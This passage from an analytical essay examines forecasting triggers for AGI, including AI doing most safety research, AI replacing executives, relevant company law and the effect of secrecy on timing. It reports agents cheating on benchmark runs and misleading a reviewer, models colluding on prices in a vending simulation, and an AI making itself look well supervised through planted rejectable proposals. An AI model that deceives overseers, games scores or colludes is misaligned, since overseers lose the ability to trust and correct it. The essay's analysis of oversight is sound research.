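Whether AI did a majority of the work therefore depends on how much involvement is required as well as on the unit of measurement. AI's share is more than 90% if collaborating is enough, 26% if it has to lead, and zero if it has to work alone.

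凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how Anthropic built the index. The company collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents. It grouped them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them in the most detailed tier. Claude investigated how staff did the tasks and how much AI was involved, and a separate copy of Claude then assigned the levels.

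This is much better evidence than a survey, because it starts from records of what people did. But the same model did the work, investigated it and rated it. If Claude tends to mistake a detailed human request for a broad one, it will rate too many tasks at level 4, and the second copy will probably make the same mistake. Epoch AI warns that ratings on its scale are quite subjective even when people make them. Anthropic could check for this bias by asking outside researchers to rate a few hundred of the same tasks without seeing Claude's answers.

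The share that Claude led had been less than 1% in February. A straight line through the two figures reaches 50% around February 2027. An S-shaped curve, which is common when a new technology spreads, would reach it earlier, in October 2026. Two points aren't enough to tell which is right, and neither forecast is specific to safety. Safety research might be ahead of the index, since AI-driven computing went to safety at twice the overall rate. It might also be behind, if safety involves more of the fuzzy tasks that Bowkis and colleagues describe.

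In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The claim rests on OpenAI's own definition and measurements. OpenAI found that, over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had involved at least one human intervention. This is consistent with the claim, because an intern works under direction, but it means that people contributed to many of the successes. OpenAI hopes to have a full automated researcher by March 2028 and expects that such a system could also do safety research.

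### Research with and without a score

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested how well AI could do one kind of safety research by itself. It covered ten common failures, including deception, flattery and giving in to "jailbreaks" (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train a small model to behave better.

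Each agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper describing it. After an AI monitor approved the code, the agent trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, and a separate program scored it on three to five benchmarks. The agent repeated this process for up to 48 hours. To prevent shortcuts, the evaluation kept the benchmark questions hidden, rejected methods that damaged the model's general abilities, and included one benchmark that the agents didn't know about. The leading method beat the untrained model on that benchmark for all ten failures.

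Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas covering seven of the failures from 28 people who averaged two and a half years in AI safety. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

The setup of the comparison strongly favoured the agents. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea but couldn't test it and try again, while the agents' winning score was the best of roughly 150. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison either. They see it as evidence for dividing the work, with people choosing the benchmarks, AI searching for methods and people refining the results. In a fairer experiment, they started 30 runs from a human idea and let AI choose the direction in 30 others. Surprisingly, the human ideas made no noticeable difference.

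In a smaller study, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the trained model scored 65% on an automated safety audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. This is a striking result for one AI system working on another, but the audit covered only the ten failures, so it is far from showing that Sonnet could replace Anthropic's alignment team.

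AI did 98% of the main study if measured by number of proposals, with 1,601 methods against 30 human ideas. But people did the less clearly defined parts of the project. They chose the ten failures, selected and validated the benchmarks, and decided what counted as cheating. An agent can work to raise a benchmark score, but somebody first has to decide that a higher score would mean a safer model.

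An AI monitor flagged suspicious runs, and Opus 4.8 reviewed them in full and confirmed that agents had cheated in 39 cases, or 2.4% of the methods. In most, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight, an agent tried to mislead the reviewer about a banned plan. None of the confirmed cases became a reported result. AI was already doing much of the checking as well as the research, so an error common to all copies of the model could have affected the research and been missed in the checking.

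Agents did far worse when they had no score to raise. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, extra money for chips and full web access. The agents couldn't look up the answers because the papers weren't public. The researchers who wrote the papers, and had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agents' work as conference reviewers would.

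The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own, then dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats and kept the same approach. Both finished with more than half of the model budget unspent.

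Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. But a repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software had nearly all the same problems, so the result doesn't seem to depend on one model or setup. Stronger models released since then, including GPT-6 Astra, might do better.

The main experiments in both studies used Opus 4.8, which makes their results easier to compare. The agents' software differed, but the larger difference was probably that Chen and colleagues' agents got a reliable score after every attempt, while Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to judge their own progress. If so, AI could do nearly all the safety research that has good benchmarks while people still did nearly all the rest. Whether AI then did a majority of safety research would depend on how much of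 each kind a company chose to do.

### How a company could hide or inflate the share

Authorship is a poor guide to who did the research. Journals and conferences commonly refuse to list AI systems as authors, because an author has to take responsibility for the work, so counting authors would credit AI with no safety research however much it did. Chen and colleagues' paper, for example, lists only three people, though AI agents devised all the winning methods.

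Accepted papers can also make AI look better than it is. As Kirgis and colleagues point out, a developer can submit many AI-written papers, announce the acceptances and never mention the rejections. If each paper had a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer that submitted 50 would get five accepted on average.

Much safety research never becomes a paper. A company may use agents to find and fix failures in a new model and keep the work internal for security or commercial reasons. Its publications may also leave out what AI contributed. In July 2026, OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model, Luna, and had saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues found no mention of this in Luna's 81-page system card, so someone reading only the card would have underestimated AI's role.

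Managers could also change what qualifies as safety research by reclassifying work. A company that wanted to report a majority could count automated monitoring as research, or move a team that writes safety policy out of the research department. One that wanted to avoid a majority could do the reverse. Neither change would alter anyone's work, and both could have an innocent explanation.

Human approval is harder to interpret. At level 4 of Epoch AI's scale, a person still approves the result, so a company could describe all such work as human research with AI assistance. That description is fair if the person checks the reasoning and sometimes rejects it, but misleading if one person has to approve 48 results in an eight-hour day, which leaves ten minutes for each. An auditor could test the review process by secretly adding 20 results with serious mistakes and counting how many the reviewers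 catch. If they caught only two, the AI would effectively be making the decisions.

### A version an auditor could check

A workable trigger has to fix the unit, the boundary and the evidence in advance. The following version applies to one named company over six months. It resolves Yes if an outside auditor finds that AI did most of the company's safety research, under these rules:

- **Scope.** The company keeps a register in which it records each project's main purpose before the project starts. Safety research means projects that aim to find, measure, reduce or contain harmful behaviour by AI systems. Routine monitoring and projects that serve capability equally don't count. The auditor also checks a sample of the company's other projects for safety research in the wrong category.
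- **Completed work.** A project counts only if the company published its results or used them in training a model or deciding whether to release one.
- **Done by AI.** An AI system chose the specific question, designed the study and drew the conclusions, and no person substantially changed any of these. People may choose a broad area, set a budget and approve the result. A person who supplies the benchmark has chosen the question.
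- **Weight.** Each project counts in proportion to its cost, including salaries and computing power at prices fixed when the question opens.
- **Evidence.** Two specialists with no stake in the company rate each project separately from logs, drafts and messages, and a third settles disagreements. Staff surveys and ratings by the company's own models don't count.
- **Result.** The auditor makes 200 random draws from the register, with every dollar of spending equally likely to come up. The trigger occurs if at least 114 draws land on projects done by AI.

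Financial auditors use the same kind of sampling to check a company's accounts. This method stops a company from raising AI's share by splitting one small job into fifty projects, because the fifty together would cost no more than the original. The threshold is 114 out of 200, or 57%, because a sample of that size has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. At 57%, the auditor can be reasonably confident that the true share is above half.

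If projects are weighted by cost, a person's month of work on an important theoretical idea will count for much less than an agent's work that uses a million dollars of computing power. Weighting by importance would be better in principle, but specialists would disagree, often for years, about how important each project was. The register also can't show whether AI's share rose because the AI improved or because the company dismissed its researchers, so the auditor should publish the number of projects done by people and by AI alongside the result.

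The rules exclude staff surveys because of the problems METR found with Anthropic's surveys. Access to the logs is the hardest condition to meet, though the access Anthropic gave six METR employees in October 2026 would probably be enough for an audit like this one. Other companies might refuse, in which case the question would have to resolve as Ambiguous.

Under these rules, Chen and colleagues' study would count as human research because people supplied the benchmarks. This keeps the trigger focused on judgement, though it may seem harsh given that agents devised every winning method. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have been close to a Yes in autumn 2026. People still set the priorities at OpenAI, and Claude led only 26% of Anthropic's R&D, even by a looser standard than this one.

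The audit would begin only after AI had done most of the safety research for six months, so a Yes would come too late for anyone who wanted to prepare for that change. The auditor could give earlier notice by publishing AI's share of the research every six months from the start. If that share rose from 5% to 25% between two audits, a government would have a good reason to ask how the company was checking the results.

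## AI in place of company executives

Another candidate trigger is the point at which AI replaces human executives in running a company, including setting budgets, hiring staff and deciding what to sell. A company could let AI do most of its safety research and still leave those decisions to people.

Running a company requires abilities that most tests leave out. A chief executive has to plan years ahead, make judgements from incomplete information, persuade investors and staff, and take responsibility when a plan fails. *A model of the final phase*, a forum post from the time of GPT-4.5, predicts that AI systems will gradually take over the management of the companies that built them. One commenter replied that AI still lacked the long-term thinking, persuasiveness and perhaps experience of dealing with people needed for the job. The commenter expected AI to become persuasive enough within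 a year or two and to think long-term in about two and a half years, but based the second estimate only on how long the problem had already lasted.

Jensen Huang's account of his job suggests that the abilities an executive needs differ from expertise. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*, he describes managing 60 people who all know more about their fields than he does. If he is right, an AI system could beat every specialist in a company on exams and still manage them badly.

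Some companies need very little managing. A firm that owns one building and collects the rent could leave its decisions to fairly simple software, and nobody would call the software AGI. So a forecaster would have to specify what kind of company the AI runs, how large the company is, and how long the AI runs it.

### The billion-dollar company

The best-known version of this trigger comes from the same podcast, recorded in March 2026. Lex Fridman, the host, proposed defining AGI as an AI system that could "start, grow, and run" a technology company worth more than $1 billion. It would have to innovate, find customers, sell to them and manage a team of agents and people. He asked whether this was five, ten, fifteen or twenty years away, and Huang replied, "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI."

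Huang thought AI could already meet Fridman's definition, which specified a billion-dollar company but didn't require it to last. He suggested that an AI agent might get lucky with a small app that a few billion people used for 50 cents each, and that the company might close soon afterwards. The agent would have started and grown a company but hardly run it. Huang put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia, his own company, at "zero percent".

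Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, notes that few AI researchers accept Fridman's definition. It is narrower than most because a successful business may not require the full range of human mental abilities.

Luck is another problem. Suppose that 100,000 agents each launch an app, and each app has a 1 in 50,000 chance of briefly making its company worth $1 billion. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 86%, even if every agent is mediocre and chooses almost at random. A definition that required the company to stay above $1 billion for five years would exclude most of these flukes, but it would also delay the answer by five years.

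### Advice, delegation and control

AI can replace an executive to different degrees:

- Advice: the AI analyses a problem and recommends something, but nothing happens until a person decides.
- Delegated decisions: people set the goal and the limits, and the AI acts within them without asking each time. It might set prices, reorder stock or choose whom to interview.
- Full control behind a nominal executive: the AI also chooses the goals and limits. A person holds the office and signs the documents, but that person's opinions no longer affect what the company does.

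AI advice to executives is already common, so a forecaster who counted it as the trigger would be predicting something that has already happened. *A model of the final phase* assumes that the heads of AI companies regularly consult their own models on strategy. Full control is closest to what the trigger is about, and a more reasonable test for it is whether the AI has as much control as a human chief executive normally has. The test can't require that nobody is able to stop the AI, because a board can dismiss a human chief executive too.

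In October 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said "shame on me" if OpenAI wasn't the first big company with an AI chief executive. He was speaking in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*. The economist Tyler Cowen suggested that AI might run only parts of the company, such as the finance department, but Altman insisted on "the whole thing". When Cowen objected that a chief executive's public role was becoming more important, Altman imagined staying on for the public-facing work while the AI made the decisions, which is close to being a nominal executive. He thought AI could run 85% of a significant division within a few years.

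Sam Altman repeated the idea in early 2026. Agarwal (2026) reported that he ultimately wanted to hand OpenAI's leadership to an AI system. *Sam Altman says not even the CEO's job is safe from AI* (Angelo, 2026) reports that he said in New Delhi that February that superintelligence would eventually run a major company better than any executive, "certainly me". He thought early versions might be only a couple of years away.

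Some months later Altman seemed to change his mind. The Next Web's *Eight months ago Altman wanted an AI CEO* quotes him as saying that the world wants to know who is responsible for a company's decisions, and that people "don't really want an AI CEO". He also said that AI still struggled badly with a kind of judgement that people are very good at. The Next Web points out that this reassuring message serves his interests because he sells AI.

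Altman's later remarks don't rule out his earlier plan. If people want a human to be responsible, OpenAI could keep one as chief executive while AI makes most of the decisions. A forecaster would then learn almost nothing from seeing a person in the job, because a person would hold it whether or not AI had taken over the decisions.

### AI with a title

A company can also give an AI system a title without giving it any power. In August 2022, the Chinese game developer NetDragon appointed Tang Yu, an AI-powered "virtual humanoid robot", as rotating chief executive of its main subsidiary. *AI-powered 'boss', staff getting along thanks to HK-listed enterprise* (Cheng, 2022) described Tang Yu discussing problems with staff in the United States and Russia at the same time, but presented it as the rotating chief executive of the listed parent company.

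In April 2024, NetDragon (2024) announced that Tang Yu had won the title of China's best virtual employee at an industry forum. The award is good evidence that Tang Yu attracted publicity, but it doesn't show that the software could approve a budget or overrule a manager. To show that Tang Yu had real power, NetDragon would have to publish examples of decisions that the software made and people carried out, preferably including some that the company's human executives had opposed.

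AI has joined boards in similar ways. Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm, said in 2014 that an algorithm called VITAL would vote on its investments. VITAL had no legal seat on the board, and in practice the firm treated it as an observer. In 2024, the Abu Dhabi holding company IHC openly gave its system, Aiden Insight, the role of a non-voting observer. An observer can influence a board only by advising it, as a good consultant does.

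### AI shopkeepers

The best evidence about delegating business decisions to AI comes from small shops. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a store in Anthropic's San Francisco office, made up of a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payments. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, had to keep the store stocked, set prices and avoid bankruptcy. It lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling them tungsten cubes at a substantial loss.

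Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, better tools and an AI manager named Seymour Cash. Cash had the title of CEO, set sales targets and approved Claudius's financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, and Claudius gave away half as many items. But much of the generosity continued in another form, because Cash tripled refunds, doubled store credits, and approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them.

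The shop became more successful, though Anthropic suspected this was despite Cash. Making Claudius check costs and delivery times before quoting a price seems to have helped much more. Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius, and a second agent adds little judgement if it makes the same mistakes. Both were ready to agree a fixed price for a January delivery of onions until an employee told them about a 1958 US law that bans such contracts.

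During a vote on what to call the AI manager, employees convinced Claudius that a colleague named Mihir had won, and it announced that he was now the actual CEO. The project's overseers had to reinstate Cash. People also checked Claudius's purchases in advance, delivered the goods and stacked the shelves. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) judged the company's agents "clearly not ready" to manage businesses by themselves. None had made a meaningful profit, even with regular help.

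*Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the office vending machine led to AI-run stores and cafés within about a year. In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco boutique run by a Claude-based agent called Luna. The company gave Luna $100,000, internet access, a corporate credit card and instructions to make a profit. According to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026), Luna was responsible for hiring, stock, prices, customers and suppliers, while human attendants greeted visitors and filled the shelves. Luna held about 20 job interviews by video call, with its camera off.

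Luna had more authority than Claudius, but its shop did badly. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) describes a shop with many candles, no price tags and high prices. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that after five months the shop had taken in about $20,000, the AI itself had cost about the same, and a little over $60,000 of the budget remained. Luna charged $48 for a book that normally sells for $25.

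Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports instead that Luna was "down $62,000" after four months. Entrepreneur may have mistaken the remaining balance for the loss. Even etailment's figures are hard to reconcile with the shop's costs. Rent of $7,500 a month would come to $37,500 over five months, nearly all the money spent from the budget. The AI bill would have used up all the revenue, leaving almost nothing for wages and stock. Andon Labs probably paid some of these costs separately, so a resolver would need full accounts to know how much the shop had lost.

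Luna's first dismissal of an employee also involved more human help than the headlines suggested. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that the employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and that Luna had forgotten its own attendance policy. According to Free Press Journal's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, staff at Andon Labs asked Luna to search its memory for the policy and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna recommended "parting ways", and people at the lab, who had noticed the problem and had the final say, reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

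People were also legally responsible for the shop. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) traces the ownership through a subsidiary to Andon Labs, which formally employs the workers. A monitoring system alerts the lab's staff when Luna breaks its instructions. According to etailment, the staff had to intervene several times because Luna didn't reliably follow employment law. One employee told the *New York Times* that she had to "boss the boss" because Luna forgot things.

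A Stockholm café run by an AI has had similar trouble. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days in November 2026. On many days, running the AI cost at least as much as the café took in.

These results are good evidence that the agents couldn't run a shop profitably without people, but much weaker evidence of how the agents compare with human managers, because nobody tested a human manager in an identical shop. Many new shops lose money, and a candle shop with rent of $7,500 a month would be hard for anyone to run profitably. Both shops also opened partly to see what an AI manager would do, so their owners had reasons to keep them open that an ordinary investor wouldn't have.

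### Simulated businesses

Simulations make comparison easier because every agent faces the same conditions. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, dealing with dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. Its score is the amount of money it has at the end, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000.

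The latest published result comes from a version of the simulation in which several models competed on the same street. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. This is about 18% of the $63,000 that a good human player could earn by one estimate, but the comparison is unfair to the model because the estimate is for a different version and competition normally lowers profits. The estimate is also only a calculation, and no person is known to have earned that much.

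A trigger based on profit alone could select an AI that no company could legally leave in charge. In the simulation, the competing models emailed each other under pseudonyms and began coordinating their prices. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and then undercut it. Real competitors who agreed on a minimum price would generally be breaking antitrust law. Lukas Petersson, a founder of Andon Labs, told reporters that more ruthless models had made higher profits in its tests.

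### Why the law keeps a person in the office

Even a much better AI manager couldn't sit on the board of most American companies. Many large ones are incorporated in Delaware, where section 141(b) of the General Corporation Law requires every director to be a natural person, meaning a human being. Section 142, which covers officers such as the chief executive, doesn't explicitly require this. It lets the bylaws or the board decide which officers a company has and what they do. But the section is written as though a person holds each office, and an AI system isn't legally a person.

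A private Delaware company could leave the post of chief executive empty. Its directors could give the post's usual powers to an AI system and appoint a human officer to keep the minutes and sign documents. A publicly traded company would find this harder, because the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 requires its principal executive and financial officers, or people doing equivalent jobs, to certify its annual and quarterly reports. The signer must be a person, since anyone who knowingly certifies a false report can go to prison.

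Britain's Companies Act 2006 is less strict about boards, since section 155 requires only one director to be a natural person and other companies can fill the remaining seats. Parliament approved a much stricter rule in 2015, but governments left it out of force for years. The act also covers people who run a company without holding office. Section 251 defines a "shadow director" as a person whose instructions the directors usually follow. An AI couldn't qualify because it isn't a person, though someone who controlled it might.

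German law is stricter. Section 76 of the Stock Corporation Act requires every member of the management board to be a natural person with full legal capacity, and the act on private limited companies applies the same rule to their managing directors. The management board must also run the company on its own responsibility.

All three countries let directors delegate a great deal. In Delaware, a company's business can run "under the direction of" its board, so the directors don't have to make everyday decisions themselves. They can't give up supervision altogether, and only they can take certain major steps, such as recommending a merger to shareholders. British directors have to exercise independent judgement under section 173 of the Companies Act, but a director who does so can lawfully agree with the AI every time, because no rule sets a minimum number of disagreements.

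If the AI makes a costly mistake, nobody can sue it, because it has no legal personality and no money of its own, so the company has to pay. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Directors can also be liable for how they supervised the company. In 1985, Delaware's Supreme Court held that Trans Union's board had been grossly negligent when it approved the company's sale in a two-hour meeting without reading the agreement.

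Delaware later allowed companies to protect directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for bad faith. A director who deliberately ignored the job and signed whatever the AI produced could be found to have acted in bad faith. German board members have less protection, because section 93 of the Stock Corporation Act makes them prove they took proper care if the company sues them.

These rules can also encourage companies to put a person's name on an AI system's work. Under section 141(e), Delaware directors are protected if they rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees or carefully chosen experts. It is less clear that they would be protected if they relied directly on an AI system. The safest course is for an officer to submit the AI's analysis as their own report. Someone who later read the board papers would see a recommendation and a decision made by people.

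California's 2026 ban on firing decisions made by AI alone also keeps a person involved. Humans reviewed the dismissal at Andon Market, so AI didn't make that decision alone. How much such a ban changes depends on the reviewer, who may well reach a different conclusion after interviewing the employee and reading the records, but who adds little by approving the AI's recommendation in thirty seconds.

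Because the law requires companies to list people as directors, official records would not show that an AI system had taken over the role, even if nobody meant to hide it. A forecasting question that depends on those records naming an AI system as a director could therefore remain unresolved for decades.

### A company without members

Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, argued in the mid-2010s that software could act through a company without any person in charge. His argument uses the limited liability company (LLC), a type of business that has members instead of shareholders. An LLC can own property, sign contracts and go to court, and its members can write most of its rules in an operating agreement. Delaware's rule that directors must be natural persons doesn't apply to LLCs.

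A person sets up an LLC as its only member, then adopts an operating agreement that requires the company to do whatever a particular piece of software decides. The person gives the company some money and withdraws. If the company survives with no members, nobody is left who can change the agreement. The software still isn't a legal person, but its decisions have legal effect because the company has to carry them out. In a variant, two LLCs own each other, so each has a member but neither has a human owner.

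The most direct objection is that an LLC usually can't survive without members. Under Delaware's LLC statute, a company with no members dissolves unless a replacement joins, normally within 90 days, and a uniform law that many other states have adopted sets a similar deadline. Bayern thought a carefully drafted operating agreement could avoid this. Critics doubt that a court would let a default rule about a temporary vacancy produce a permanently ownerless company. Legislators could also close the loophole as soon as somebody used it.

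There are also practical objections. The company would need a registered agent to receive legal papers, and a bank would normally ask which individual controlled it. Somebody would have to keep the software running, and that person could influence it by threatening to stop.

Bayern's argument matters for forecasting even if the memberless company would fail. A person could remain as the sole member, keep the same operating agreement and never interfere. That would be much safer legally and almost as effective. Delaware doesn't require an LLC to name its members or managers when it registers, so outsiders could easily miss the arrangement.

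### The executive who approves 99.5%

A researcher with access to a company's records might count approvals to detect whether an executive is in charge in name only. Suppose an AI system sends a chief executive 2,000 proposals a year and she approves 1,990 of them, or 99.5%. The AI would then appear to be running the company.

Now suppose that 20 of the year's proposals would do serious harm. If she reads everything carefully, approves all the good proposals and catches half of the harmful ones, she rejects 10 and prevents ten serious mistakes a year. If she reads nothing and rejects every two-hundredth proposal to look conscientious, she also rejects 10, but she prevents only about one serious mistake every ten years. Her approval rate is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show whether she reviews the proposals carefully.

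The size of the decisions also matters. If the 1,990 approved proposals involve $500 million in total, and one of those she rejected was a $2 billion acquisition, she has blocked 80% of the money at stake. The AI might also have learned what she will accept and stopped proposing anything she would refuse. Her approval rate would then rise to 100%, but her preferences would still guide the company. Experienced human deputies do this too, and boards approve most of what their chief executives propose.

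A lower rate wouldn't prove that she was in control either. An AI could include a few obviously bad proposals for her to reject, to make its proposals look well supervised. Seymour Cash, which had real authority over Claudius, approved about 89% of requests for lenient treatment and still exercised poor judgement.

The time available for each decision and a test with planted mistakes are more revealing, as with human sign-off on AI research. Ten minutes on each of 2,000 proposals would take her about an hour and a half per working day. At the same pace, 20,000 proposals would take 15 hours a day, so she couldn't be reading them all properly, although she might still study the largest.

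A change of executive would be an even better test. If a cautious executive replaced an ambitious one and the company soon cut its debts and cancelled its expansion, the executive would clearly still matter. The AI would probably be in control if three very different people held the job in turn and the company's plans never changed, though the auditor would have to rule out a strong board or a long-term contract as the cause.

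### What other records could reveal

Board minutes are an obvious source of evidence about who makes a company's decisions. British companies must keep minutes of directors' meetings for at least ten years, and Delaware shareholders can ask to inspect certain board records if they have a proper purpose. But minutes usually record what the directors decided, with little about where the idea came from. If the same AI system wrote the proposal, the briefing papers and the minutes, the paperwork could look orderly whether or not the directors had contributed to the plan. Earlier drafts would be more useful, because they might show a director changing it.

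Public filings mostly show who holds an office. American public companies must announce the appointment or departure of a chief executive within four business days, and British directors must now verify their identities. An unusual pattern in the filings could still suggest that the office holder is not in charge. In the 1990s, residents of the Channel Island of Sark were directors of thousands of companies that other people ran. If one person were listed as the only human director of 400 busy companies, a reader of the register would have good reason to suspect that someone or something else was making the decisions.

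The chief executive's pay could provide another clue. If it fell from $15 million a year to $300,000 just as the company introduced an AI manager, the board might have decided that the job had become mostly formal. But some founders take almost no salary while keeping complete control, and a nominal executive might demand high pay for accepting legal responsibility for a machine's decisions.

Access rights are probably the best evidence. Claudius couldn't make a payment without a person, while Luna had a company card. An auditor could check who can move money, dismiss staff, change the AI's instructions or switch it off, then check the logs for who has used those powers. Outsiders would need the company's permission to see any of this. If nobody has used a power in three years, the human executive may be satisfied with the AI's work, or may no longer understand the business well enough to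 intervene.

### When a company credits AI for other changes

Companies can also exaggerate how far AI has replaced their executives. Angelo describes a "great flattening", in which some large firms have used AI to help merge departments and cut middle management. At Moderna, one executive now runs both human resources and technology. Such a merger removes an executive post, but the remaining executive may simply be doing both jobs.

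Suppose a struggling retailer dismisses three of its twelve executives to save money and announces that AI has taken over their work. Investors may prefer this explanation to one about falling sales. A forecaster could check whether the AI system was in use before the three left, which of their decisions it now makes, and whether the other nine executives are working longer hours. If the company hires two replacements the following year, AI probably hadn't taken over much of the work.

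Hidden human workers sometimes do work that a company attributes to AI. In 2025, US prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with defrauding investors. They alleged that he had advertised purchases as made by AI while workers in the Philippines completed them by hand, and that the automation rate was effectively zero. A founder could similarly write the decisions of an "AI chief executive" in private and announce them through the software.

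Securities law gives companies some reason to be careful about what they say about their use of AI. In 2024, the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment advisers for false claims about how they used it. A claim that AI runs a company therefore deserves more weight in an official filing than at a product launch. The claim still wouldn't show which decisions the AI makes, because a company could truthfully describe an AI system that sets prices as part of its management.

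## Comparing the triggers and writing a question that can be resolved

Official records may never show that AI has taken over from a company's executives, and the other triggers also have weaknesses. The table rates each trigger on the five tests, with separate rows for automated research and self-sustaining acceleration. The ratings are judgements, and a reader could reasonably rate some triggers higher or lower.

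| Trigger | Visibility | Sharpness | Independence of the resolver | Resistance to obscuring | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus battery | Good: the system needs a public report | Fair: exam scores are exact, but the Turing test has no pass mark | Fair: a committee can decide, but a developer's statement can also be enough | Fair: a robot is hard to fake on uncut video, but developers can train for the tests | Late: it probably waits for robotics |
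| Developer's announcement | Good: anyone can read and date it | Poor: the company chooses what AGI means | Poor: the speaker sells the product | Poor: a company can make or withhold one cheaply | Erratic: it follows the company's interests |
| Expert panel's vote | Good: the organisers can publish the count | Good for the vote, fair for the standard behind it | Good: members come from many fields | Fair: members can judge only systems on sale | Late: a majority takes time to form |
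| AI automates AI research | Poor: it happens inside a company | Fair: the preference test is clear, but no company runs it | Poor without outside access | Poor: a company can keep its best system secret | Early: it precedes most effects on other work |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | Poor: detecting it takes private spending records | Fair: the mathematics is exact, but the measurements are rough | Poor without outside access | Poor: extra chips can look like AI's contribution | Early to begin, late to confirm |
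| AI does most safety research | Poor: outsiders see only some of the papers | Fair: an auditor can fix the unit and the scope | Good with an outside auditor | Poor: managers can reclassify projects | Fairly early: people may still run the company |
| AI replaces executives | Poor: a person still holds the office | Poor: control shifts by degrees | Poor: the company holds the logs | Poor: company law itself keeps a person in the post | Uncertain: firms may wait long after AI is able |

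No trigger does well on every criterion. The triggers that outsiders can see most easily tend to come late or test narrow skills, while those closest to the change happen inside companies, which show the public their products but not their research process.

Public tests leave out work such as choosing a research direction because outsiders can easily check only short tasks with clear answers. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research warns that it is very hard to know whether test results apply outside the settings evaluators used.

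Outside access would improve most of the ratings for the internal triggers, since an auditor could see the research and judge it independently. It would not improve the timing of the Metaculus battery, because someone would still have to get a robot to assemble the model car.

### One company from 2027 to 2031

Suppose that a developer called Dunmore reaches every trigger within five years. The company and all its dates are invented.

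From October 2027, AI agents do most of Dunmore's safety research. By January 2028, the company has an internal system that it would rather rely on than the best human researchers. That May, its chief executive, who is raising money, announces AGI at the launch of an older and weaker model. By February 2029, AI makes the company's main decisions and the chief executive signs them. In January 2030, Dunmore starts selling a system that beats strong professionals in every office occupation, and that August it shows a robot building the model Ferrari.

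| Trigger | When it happens | When outsiders can confirm it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's announcement | May 2028 | May 2028 | None |
| AI does most safety research | March 2028, after six months | September 2028, in an auditor's report | 6 months |
| AI automates AI research | January 2028 | October 2028, after an evaluator compares AI with human teams | 9 months |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | June 2028 | December 2029, once the trend is clear | 18 months |
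| Metaculus battery | March 2030, when the system could first pass | August 2030, at the demonstration | 5 months |
| AI replaces executives | February 2029 | November 2030, after an audit of who uses which powers | 21 months |
| Expert panel's vote | January 2030, when a qualifying system goes on sale | May 2031, when a majority agrees | 16 months |

Two forecasters who expected AGI in 2028 and 2031 could both be right about Dunmore. The public would also learn of the events out of order, because automated research happens first but becomes public third, after an announcement about a model that couldn't automate research.

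If Dunmore had refused to let in the auditors and the evaluator, three rows of the table would have no confirmation date, even though Dunmore's AI would have been the same. The order is also a guess, because faster progress in robotics could put the Metaculus battery before the change in management.

### How secrecy alone moves a forecast

Suppose that a capability exists inside a company and has a 15% chance of becoming public each quarter, through a launch, a leak or an evaluator's report. The chance that it first becomes public in quarter n is

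0.85^(n−1) × 0.15,

and the average wait is 1 / 0.15, or about 6.7 quarters, which is 20 months. The chance that it has become public passes 50% in the fifth quarter. After three years there is still a 14% chance that nobody outside knows.

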